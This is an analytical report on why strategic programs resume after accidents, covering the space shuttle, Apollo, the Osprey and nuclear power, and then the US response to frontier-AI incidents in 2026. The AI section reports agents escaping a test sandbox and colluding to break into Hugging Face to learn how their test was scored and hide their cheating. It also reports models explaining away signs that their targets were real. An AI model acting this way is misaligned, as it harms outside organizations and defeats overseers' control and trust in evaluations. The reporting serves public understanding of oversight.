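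Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued in *Success Matters* (2005) that the public tolerates military deaths mainly when it expects to win. The same may be true of the shuttle, whose support weakened as people lost confidence in the repairs. By this reasoning, a first fatal accident does limited political harm if the sponsor can explain it, but a series suggests that the program is failing. The US Navy's airships fit this pattern better than the Osprey does.

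### What the official limits allow

American rules also treat crews and bystanders differently. NASA required commercial spacecraft carrying astronauts to the International Space Station to have no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew over a mission of up to 210 days. It estimated that the shuttle's risk near the end of its service was about three times as high.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, sets a limit for the public. The expected number of casualties must be no more than 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. To compare the two, suppose that a spacecraft carries four astronauts and that all of them die if it is lost. At NASA's limit, the expected number of crew deaths per mission is:

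4 × 1/270 ≈ 0.015

This is about 150 times the public limit. But the FAA also limits the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million per launch, and an astronaut's permitted risk of 1 in 270 is about 3,700 times that. The ratio therefore depends heavily on what one counts. Starr's ratio of a thousand lies between the two results.

The limits cover different harms. NASA's applies to the probability of losing a crew during launch, months in orbit and the return to Earth. The FAA's covers only the launch and includes serious injuries as well as deaths. It is also an average, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty counts the same as a 1 in a million chance of 100. People who dread catastrophes would probably see those two risks very differently.

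### The schoolteacher and the Marines

Public support for the shuttle was almost the same after Challenger as after Columbia, and flights stopped for a similar length of time. Challenger's crew included Christa McAuliffe, a high school teacher, while Columbia carried no comparable civilian. This is evidence against the idea that the public excuses only the deaths of professionals.

Most people still supported flying civilians. In the USA Today poll, 73 percent would still have allowed people like McAuliffe on the shuttle, while 21 percent would have limited crews to the military and NASA. Six weeks after the accident, 69 percent thought civilians should take part in future missions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). NZPA's *American children remain fans of space projects* reports that children were keener than adults to keep sending civilians. NASA was more cautious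 than the public and did not fly McAuliffe's backup, Barbara Morgan, until 2007, after she had become a full astronaut.

McAuliffe had volunteered, however, so her case shows only that the public did not insist on professional astronauts. Volunteering for spaceflight also did not mean she accepted a launch that the booster's engineers had advised against the night before.

The Marines who died near Tucson in April 2000 had even less choice. Fifteen of the 19 were passengers aboard an Osprey that was still being tested. They had joined the Marine Corps voluntarily, but they boarded that aircraft under orders. Yet test flights stopped for a much shorter time after their deaths than after the December crash, which killed only the four-man crew. One would expect the opposite if officials gave more weight to the deaths of people who had not chosen to fly in the Osprey.

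The two Osprey crashes are a weak test, because wider doubts about the aircraft had grown by December. But they suggest that officials accept the deaths of service members without asking whether each one chose the particular risk. The deaths of the passengers and McAuliffe are not evidence about bystanders such as the villagers killed at Xichang, who had not agreed to take part in anything.

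## Accident commissions and the decision to resume

After the loss of Challenger, most Americans wanted the shuttle to fly again, but only once investigators had found the cause. An accident commission therefore has some influence over when a program resumes. Four well-known American inquiries differed greatly in independence, but independence had little to do with which programs recovered.

### Webb's promise to President Johnson

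After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA administrator James Webb asked President Johnson to let the agency run the investigation itself. According to *The Apollo Spacecraft*, he promised to assign blame truthfully, including to himself and his managers where appropriate.

The resulting board had eight members, and its chairman ran a NASA research center. Only two members came from outside the agency, an Air Force officer and an explosives expert from the Bureau of Mines, according to *Moonport*. One of the NASA members, Maxime Faget, was head of engineering at the center that managed the spacecraft, so he helped judge his own organization's work. An engineer from North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft, sat in on several meetings believing he was a member, but he took part for only a day.

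Congress accepted this arrangement. A House subcommittee postponed its hearings until the board had reported, and the Senate committee at first questioned only senior NASA officials. But *Chariots for Apollo* describes many reporters complaining that the full story would never come out, because most board members worked for NASA.

The board finished in about ten weeks, and its members agreed on every finding. Time reported that the severity of its report surprised Webb, though he did not dispute it. NASA's employees were evidently willing to criticize bad wiring and poor workmanship. But an inquiry run by the agency offers little protection against the kind of concealment that had kept the Phillips report from Congress.

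### Two presidential commissions

President Carter chose outsiders to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. *Executive Order 12130* allowed the commission up to twelve members, none of them full-time employees of the executive branch. This excluded the staff of the nuclear regulator, the NRC, whose own conduct was in question. John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, led the commission. Its members included a state governor, a union president and a woman who lived near the plant.

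In 1986 President Reagan chose William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to lead the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Its 13 members included Neil Armstrong and the physicist Richard Feynman. Some members had ties to the program. Sally Ride was still an active astronaut, and Albert Wheelon was an executive at Hughes, which built satellites.

The Rogers Commission's staff list includes a NASA astronaut and a NASA human factors specialist among the investigators, although House Democrats later praised the commission for employing NASA staff only in administrative jobs. Most of the other investigators came from bodies such as the FBI and the Defense Department. The commission could not at first compel testimony, although Reagan was ready to grant it that power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe*. Rogers told reporters that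 the inquiry was "not adversarial" toward NASA.

### The fight over the Columbia board

By 2003 NASA had a standing plan for disasters, written after Challenger. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated an investigation board about 90 minutes after controllers lost contact with Columbia. The plan automatically gave most of the seats to people who held safety and command posts in the military and other agencies, and O'Keefe named a retired admiral, Harold Gehman, as chairman.

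The plan's weakness was the charter, which told the board to work "in accordance with direction from the NASA Administrator". Fifteen House Democrats quoted that phrase in a February 6 letter to President Bush, according to SpaceRef's *Science Democrats Seek Comprehensive and Clearly Independent Accident Review Board* (2003). They wanted the board to report to the president and Congress, with staff from outside NASA. The agency revised the charter that day, but Bart Gordon, one of the signers, replied that the changes fell short.

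Republicans joined in at a hearing six days later. Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House Science Committee, wanted written assurance that the board did not need NASA's approval for how it worked, and Gordon said the existing rules would not pass anybody's "smell test". The Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Panel Autonomy Avowed* reported that O'Keefe agreed to further changes.

The board wanted more independence too. The charter O'Keefe signed on February 18 gave the board its own staff, budget and records. It also let the chairman appoint new members and let members who disagreed publish minority reports. A week later, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Gehman asked O'Keefe to remove the top managers of Columbia's flight from the investigation, and O'Keefe reassigned several people. The board also moved its files from a NASA database to a server the Justice Department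 set up.

The board still depended partly on NASA. The agency administered the money that paid the outside members, and thousands of its employees and contractors helped with the investigation. To check their work, the board had a technical team, led by a Navy nuclear engineer, that could repeat NASA's tests.

Witnesses could speak to the board in confidence and without taking an oath. This encouraged them to admit mistakes, but it meant that NASA and Congress had to decide separately whether anyone should be held responsible.

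| | Apollo 204 Review Board, 1967 | Kemeny Commission, 1979 | Rogers Commission, 1986 | Columbia board, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | NASA's administrator | The president | The president | NASA's administrator; the board later added five members |
| Members | 8, six of them from NASA | 12, none a full-time executive branch employee | 13, including an active astronaut | 13, including one NASA center director |
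| Staff | Mostly NASA and its contractors | Its own lawyers and investigators | About 50, with few NASA investigators | About 120 investigators |
| Powers | Control of the spacecraft and records | Subpoenas, granted by Congress | Full access to NASA's data; subpoenas if needed | Control of the debris, independent tests, confidential interviews |
| Duration | About ten weeks | About six months | Four months | Nearly seven months |
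| Mandate | Cause of the fire and how to prevent another | Investigate and explain the accident | Probable cause and corrective action | Cause of the accident, later widened to the whole shuttle program |

Congress later required an independent inquiry. Under *42 USC 16842*, the president must set up a nonpartisan commission within seven days of the loss of a shuttle, the space station, or a crewed American spacecraft that the government owns or uses under contract. A NASA administrator could no longer keep the only official inquiry inside the agency, as Webb had.

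### From an open question to a list of repairs

An inquiry first helps a program resume by giving Congress a reason to wait. In 1986 Congress agreed to delay further action until it had the Rogers Commission's findings. Yet the inquiries took up only a small part of each pause. The Apollo board worked for about ten weeks of a 20-month pause in crewed flights, the Rogers Commission for four months of 32, and the Columbia board for nearly seven months of 30. NASA spent most of the remaining time on repairs and testing.

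Naming the cause of an accident narrows the debate over whether to resume. Once investigators had blamed a booster joint for the Challenger accident, people who doubted the shuttle could ask whether NASA had fixed the joint, which is much easier to answer than whether the shuttle should fly at all. A commission's recommendations then turn the remaining doubts into tasks for engineers. The Columbia board made 29 recommendations and wanted 15 of them carried out before the next flight.

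A week after receiving the Rogers Commission's report, Reagan told NASA to carry out the recommendations and to explain within 30 days how it would do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Asks NASA Report in 30 Days*. He also said the country must press on with its space program.

Officials usually decided to continue long before the inquiry ended. O'Keefe told Congress 11 days after the Columbia accident that extending the life of the remaining shuttles was "a good investment". In 1986, officials drafted a recommendation to replace Challenger more than two months before the Rogers Commission reported. The commissions influenced the conditions and timing of the return to flight much more than the decision to return.

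### Three recommendations that NASA did not meet

The last step is to certify the repairs. In June 2003, two months before the Columbia board reported, O'Keefe appointed the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey to lead a group that would check NASA's work. He had promised to carry out the board's recommendations to the letter, according to Spaceflight Now.

On June 27, 2005, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005) judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations and had not fully met the other three. Those three were to stop the fuel tank from shedding debris, make the orbiter more resistant to impacts, and develop a way to inspect and repair its heat protection in orbit. They covered the whole sequence that killed Columbia's crew, from the loss of foam to the unrepaired wing. The 12 that NASA met included digitizing photographs and restoring a standard definition of stray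 debris, so counting recommendations makes the result look better than it was.

The group warned that the tank "will always shed debris, perhaps even pieces large enough to do significant damage". It added that failing to meet a recommendation did not make the shuttle unsafe, and it refused to judge whether the next flight was safe enough, which was NASA's job. The agency formally accepted the remaining risk, and Discovery took off 29 days after the group's verdict.

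The large piece of foam lost during that launch came from a ramp on the side of the tank. NASA had rebuilt part of this ramp but left most of it unchanged, because it knew of no foam loss from such ramps since a design change in the early 1980s. The list of repairs was still useful because it had led NASA to add the cameras that recorded the loss.

Seven members of NASA's Return to Flight Task Group thought the whole return-to-flight effort had gone badly (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*). Before the launch, they complained that "best effort" had replaced firm requirements. Work that NASA had first called mandatory became a goal when it proved difficult. They also quoted a senior program manager who told a review meeting that "Items don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody at the table objected.

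They put much of the blame on the schedule. In late February 2003, less than a month after the accident, NASA was aiming to fly on July 21 of that year. Discovery flew on July 26, 2005, two years later than planned, but for most of that time the next launch seemed only a few months away. Engineers said they would have chosen different solutions if they had known how much time they had.

Crippen and colleagues also suggested that NASA may have been wrong to accept all 15 of the board's recommendations before studying them. The agency could have compared them with its existing list of the shuttle's hazards. Instead it spent at least $1.5 billion, some of which might have been used to reduce other risks. This is a serious objection to any repair list, because investigators naturally concentrate on the last accident, and the next one may have a different cause. But NASA had just lost a crew after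 trusting its own ranking of hazards, and Congress would probably not have let it choose which recommendations to follow.

President Bush's decision to retire the shuttle also made compliance harder. NASA dropped its long-term plan for strengthening the orbiter because the fleet had only five years left.

### Do commissions change policy?

Political scientists disagree about whether commissions produce reform or mainly calm the public. Amy Zegart argued in her 2004 article *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* that treating them all as delaying tactics is too cynical. Some are meant to win public support for a president's plans, others to give officials new information or to broker agreement between rival groups.

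Jordan Tama's book *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) is even more optimistic. He measured the influence of national security commissions partly by whether the government adopted their main proposals. Commissions set up after a crisis did better by this measure, and he argues that a respected panel can bring politicians together while they still feel pressure to act. One of his main cases is the 9/11 Commission, whose proposal for a director of national intelligence became law within months.

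In a 2009 article, Birkland called many "lessons learned" reports "fantasy documents" that mostly prove someone in authority has done something. It is hard to test whether anyone learned from them, and people tend to ignore them after publication.

The shuttle's history gives both sides some support, depending on when one measures. At a House hearing after the Challenger inquiry, Representative Manuel Lujan commended NASA for complying with the Rogers recommendations, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. He added that there were subtler problems with attitudes rather than procedures. A count of adopted recommendations in 1988 would have shown success, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that managers had undone many of the changes NASA had made in response to Rogers.

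The Columbia board also expected its influence to fade. It wrote that NASA's energy for reform "will inevitably dissipate over time" and that only the White House and Congress could enforce the deeper changes.

### What the mandates left out

The case for these inquiries is that they earn back trust. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted that NASA had at first appeared to withhold information, but began releasing much more at the commission's suggestion. The Columbia board received about 3,000 submissions from the public and followed up on more than 750. People had better reasons to trust the shuttle program after this work, even if some of the repairs were incomplete.

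The opposing view is that a commission can hardly threaten a program if its mandate assumes the program will continue. The Rogers Commission described its objective as a return to safe flight and did not review the budget. It ended by urging the nation to keep supporting NASA. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board supported flying again as soon as it was safe, and issued its recommendations "with the resolve to continue human space flight".

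A panel of engineers, officers and academics has no obvious authority to end a national program, and it is reasonable to leave that choice to elected officials. But those officials err when they treat a report on how to resume as an answer to whether they should. After the Challenger accident in 1986, officials in Washington hardly discussed giving up the shuttle. The Columbia board did more to raise the question in 2003. It supported the program but called for a national debate on a replacement, and its demand for recertification made it much clearer what keeping the shuttle would require.

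In its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), the Kemeny Commission declined to say whether the country should continue with nuclear power, because the answer depended on economic and political questions it had not studied. Members considered recommending a moratorium on new construction permits, but no version won a majority.

### Kemeny and the missing orders

A respected inquiry is not enough to revive a program. American utilities did not start ordering reactors again in the 1980s, even though the Kemeny Commission's inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident was independent, quick and detailed. The commission blamed the attitudes of regulators and the industry as well as the equipment, and the government and the industry then made extensive changes.

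After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter rejected the Kemeny Commission's proposal to replace the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator, and gave the agency's chairman more power instead. The Kemeny report may have alarmed people, but public support for new plants had largely recovered by January 1980.

More complete reforms would not have given utilities with spare capacity a reason to buy reactors, whereas NASA still had work that only the shuttle could do.

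## How the US government responded to the AI incidents of 2026

The accident commissions investigated programs that governments owned or licensed, but private companies own frontier AI, and the US government doesn't license it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. By early December, the federal government had not made any of them stop training or selling models. The companies paused some of their own work, usually for a few weeks, and then resumed it.

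### A national priority before the summer

The US government treated frontier AI as strategic well before these incidents. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", mainly against China. It also promised to remove regulations that held companies back (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

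President Trump signed two directives in early June. The first, an executive order, called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models so that flaws could be fixed before release. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

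The second directive, a national security memorandum, told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and buy it from several suppliers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* criticizes the previous administration for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The government was making each supplier easier to replace while relying more on AI. Agencies also had to ensure that no company could, without prior approval, disable or modify a system that troops depend on. A developer that wanted to withdraw a faulty model from military use might therefore need permission.

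Klare sees the June directives as a turn toward caution, because they also called for testing and outside review. He attributes the change partly to earlier cases in which models got around their guardrails and partly to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was very good at finding flaws in software. Some tightening had therefore begun before the summer's disclosures.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

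The government's treatment of Anthropic shows that it can punish one AI supplier while speeding up its own use of AI. During contract negotiations in February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government.

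Courts have disagreed about whether the government's actions against Anthropic were legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

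On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, although Klare reports that many federal agencies still use Claude. The Pentagon depended less on a single supplier than NASA had after the Apollo fire. Two months after blacklisting Anthropic, it had agreements with eight AI companies. The most severe federal action against an AI developer in 2026 was a penalty for restricting a model's use, not for losing control of one.

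### Break-ins during tests

The incidents the companies reported happened during cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, a developer asks a model to break into a practice target, often with the usual safeguards turned off, to find out how dangerous the model could be.

The most serious incident involved OpenAI. In July a large group of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment meant to have no internet access. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were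 the intruders and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp what this meant. They repaired the affected system, and evaluations restarted within days.

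OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake involving an outside testing company, Irregular, had left them connected. In the case with the most serious impact, a model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

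Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September it reported a fourth case and judged that the models had misbehaved, because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Meta disclosed a similar incident, also involving Irregular, in early August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in its July tests, for which it had deliberately connected models to the internet.

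The public knows about several of these cases only because the companies searched their records and reported what they found. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, so there may be others that nobody has found.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI shut down the research model that had led the attack, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. The halt applied only to that model, which the company had never planned to release, just as the SL-1 accident ended only one reactor design.

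OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and restarted on August 28, less than six weeks after the company learned of its role in the break-in. The repairs included better isolation of test environments and closer monitoring, which OpenAI estimated would add roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it monitors.

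It is unclear how much of this pause the break-in caused. OpenAI was also preparing a new model, Astra, which was not involved in the attack but was the first the company rated "Critical" for hacking ability. OpenAI's policy already required a pause in development at that level (Fortune, 2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". The break-in probably made the pause earlier and broader, but OpenAI's policy would have required some delay for Astra anyway.

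OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that only a small group of testers could at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to widen access later, whereas the shuttle permanently lost its role in launching commercial satellites.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day its search found the first suspicious records. But in mid-August it said it would not need to pause development of its most capable models if the safeguards in its latest risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

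The companies made all these decisions themselves. No federal agency could withhold a license from an AI developer the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold one from reactor owners after Three Mile Island.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate part of the incident. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

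In July OpenAI (2026) said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) corrected an important part of that account. It found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could hide their cheating. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

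The investigators were independent of OpenAI, but the company decided what they could examine. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to its own research computers, and its planned repairs. It could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They admitted that they made some drafting choices because they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

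METR's investigators worked by invitation and had less independence than the Columbia board eventually won from NASA. They could not compel anyone to testify.

Anthropic later signed a broader agreement with METR. It lets investigators see records from outside the period of the incidents and employees share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

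### The White House accord

On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, officials presented the leading AI companies with a voluntary review process. They had been working on it since Trump ordered it in June, so it did not begin as a response to the break-in. Nolan reports that developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, but that the administration did not plan to publish the rules.

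The accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29 was a more direct response. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

- controls on each model during training and use, including measures to stop it from hacking other systems
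- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, concludes that the accord made self-regulation the US government's official response to the safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord four days after his company lost in the appeals court, and called it only "a start".

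Trump didn't want the accord to slow the industry. On the same day, he repeated his support for building data centers quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety.

The accord became more specific on December 3. Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards.

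After Three Mile Island, new federal rules and inspectors backed the nuclear industry's effort to police itself, but the accord has no such backing. Audits could still be useful if the auditors publish bad results or a company's directors act on them.

### Subpoenas, a lawsuit and bills

Other parts of government have more power to compel the companies. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. The commission had opened its inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission enforces consumer protection law against unfair and deceptive practices, so it is better placed to ask whether a company misled its customers than whether the company should keep training larger models.

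California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. It may therefore matter what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

In Congress, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian control. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, objected to leaving oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus". When AI is treated as a security matter, the public may not be able to see the rules. Lawmakers were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Neither bill appears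 to have become law.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30 Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

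This went further than Anthropic's position in August, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would make it a precaution. The summer's events may still have influenced the decision, since the company had already concluded that its pre-release tests had given no warning of such serious misbehavior.

The pause may have little effect on AI progress because smaller-scale research continues. As with Apollo, the time lost may be shorter than the pause itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

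### Who imposed what

| Response | Date in 2026 | Who imposed it | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of the model that led the Hugging Face attack | July | OpenAI | Halt for that model |
| Stop to cybersecurity evaluations | July 23 | Anthropic | Pause |
| Stop to some model training | July and August | OpenAI | Pause of two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents | July and August | OpenAI, by invitation | None |
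| Limits on Astra's cybersecurity uses | September | OpenAI | Narrowed use at release |
| White House accord | September 29 | Trump and six companies, voluntarily | None; audits to follow |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | From the summer | Federal agency | None |
| Lawsuit against OpenAI | November 16 | California | None |
| Bills in Congress | From the summer | Not in force | None |
| Delay of the next model's training | November 30 | Anthropic | Pause of at least six weeks |

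Responses marked "None" in the table have not stopped or restricted any model, but they may still matter later, particularly if California wins in court.

The government's reaction fits the older pattern of protecting a strategic program, but is weak evidence for that pattern. Nobody has attributed any deaths to these incidents, and a government might also have left an ordinary industry alone after break-ins that did limited damage. The companies also had commercial reasons to keep the pauses short. Officials clearly gave military need as their reason for acting only in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began months before the disclosures.

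It is also early to judge the government's response. The White House took almost 11 months after Challenger to settle the shuttle's new role, and less than five months have passed since OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. The newsletter Transformer judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

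## Whether frontier AI would survive a fatal disaster

The AI incidents of 2026 led to short pauses, but they killed nobody. Families have blamed chatbots for suicides, yet no single accident involving frontier AI has killed a large number of people. Any forecast of what would follow such a disaster has to rely on what happened to the older programs and on how closely frontier AI resembles them.

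The forecast also depends on which activities would stop. A company could stop training more capable models and keep selling the ones it has. Most customers would accept this year's model in place of next year's, but a government that expects a rival to build next year's model would not. A halt to development would therefore affect ordinary users fairly little at first, and most of the resistance would come from officials, investors and the companies.

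### Rivalry, money and defensive AI

Officials in Washington talk about AI much as their predecessors talked about the Moon landing. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* describes AI leadership as a strategic imperative for both the United States and China. The think tank commentary *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026) says the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable models, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

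The rivalry between the United States and China might protect AI even more than the space race protected Apollo. Soviet crewed flights stopped three months after the Apollo fire, so neither side could pull far ahead while the other made repairs. An AI disaster in the United States would probably not stop work in China unless it also frightened Chinese leaders. Models that anyone can download would stay in use because nobody can recall them.

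Officials might hesitate to stop AI development after a fatal disaster simply because they feared a recession. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) puts leading American companies' projected spending on AI infrastructure at more than $700 billion in 2026. The whole Apollo program cost less than half that at today's prices.

But distributive politics probably protects AI less than the scale of spending suggests. The Osprey had contracts in 47 states, and its workers knew that their jobs depended on the aircraft, whereas many voters expect AI to take jobs away. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and only 6 percent expected it to add any. Data centers also became an issue in major races before the midterm elections. A legislator with a data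 center in the district would hear from voters on both sides.

Companies can offer AI as the best defense against harm from AI, an advantage that none of the older programs had. A crashed Osprey was never an argument for buying more Ospreys. But if a terrorist used a model to design a disease, developers could say that the country urgently needed better models to find a cure. Many people might accept this. In a September poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

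### Bystanders, private owners and faults without a simple repair

The victims of an AI disaster would probably be members of the public, and the older cases offer little evidence of how a democracy reacts when a strategic program kills many bystanders. China kept launching rockets after the Xichang crash, but most Chinese people had little chance to object. A disaster in the United States would lead to lawsuits and hearings, and an election would follow within two years.

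If an AI disaster killed people in another country, its government could ban American models, much as Denmark closed Greenland's airspace to armed bombers. It would have no legal power to close a data center in the United States, although it might try sabotage.

Private ownership also makes frontier AI vulnerable, because developers depend on investors to fund data centers, and investors can withdraw without waiting for a commission or a vote. Utilities stopped ordering reactors without waiting for either, and airlines gave up Concorde when it lost money. The US government could pay for AI itself if private money disappeared, but it would probably pay for military needs first. The result might resemble American nuclear power after 1979, when the Navy kept ordering reactors although utilities had stopped.

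Whether engineers can diagnose the fault could also matter. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI with Apollo. NASA's engineers understood every component of their spacecraft and could trace the fire to its probable causes. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without learning what went wrong inside. CNAS similarly argues that making models reliably follow human intentions still requires new scientific discoveries, not just more engineering.

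This difference may not do much to prevent resumption. NASA resumed Apollo without knowing what had ignited the fire, because it could remove most of the conditions that had made the fire deadly. AI companies can take similar measures outside the model, such as isolating test environments and monitoring agents more closely, and a commission could turn these into a list of repairs. The Osprey flew for more than a decade with a clutch fault that nobody fully understood. A sponsor determined to continue would probably accept an incomplete repair for AI too, which would leave a greater risk of another disaster. More capable models may also find ways around the new barriers, a risk NASA did not face when it fireproofed its spacecraft.

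### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars show that a technology can survive the failure of one company's program. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road. The software had failed to classify her consistently, and the employee behind the wheel was looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, and in December 2020 it sold the program to a smaller company, Aurora.

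In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet, but she survived. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits and expanded to more cities.

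Neither accident was the only reason for what followed. Both programs were also losing a lot of money, and Uber kept its program for more than two years after Herzberg's death. But the cases suggest that officials and investors can abandon one company when a competitor offers the same technology with a better record.

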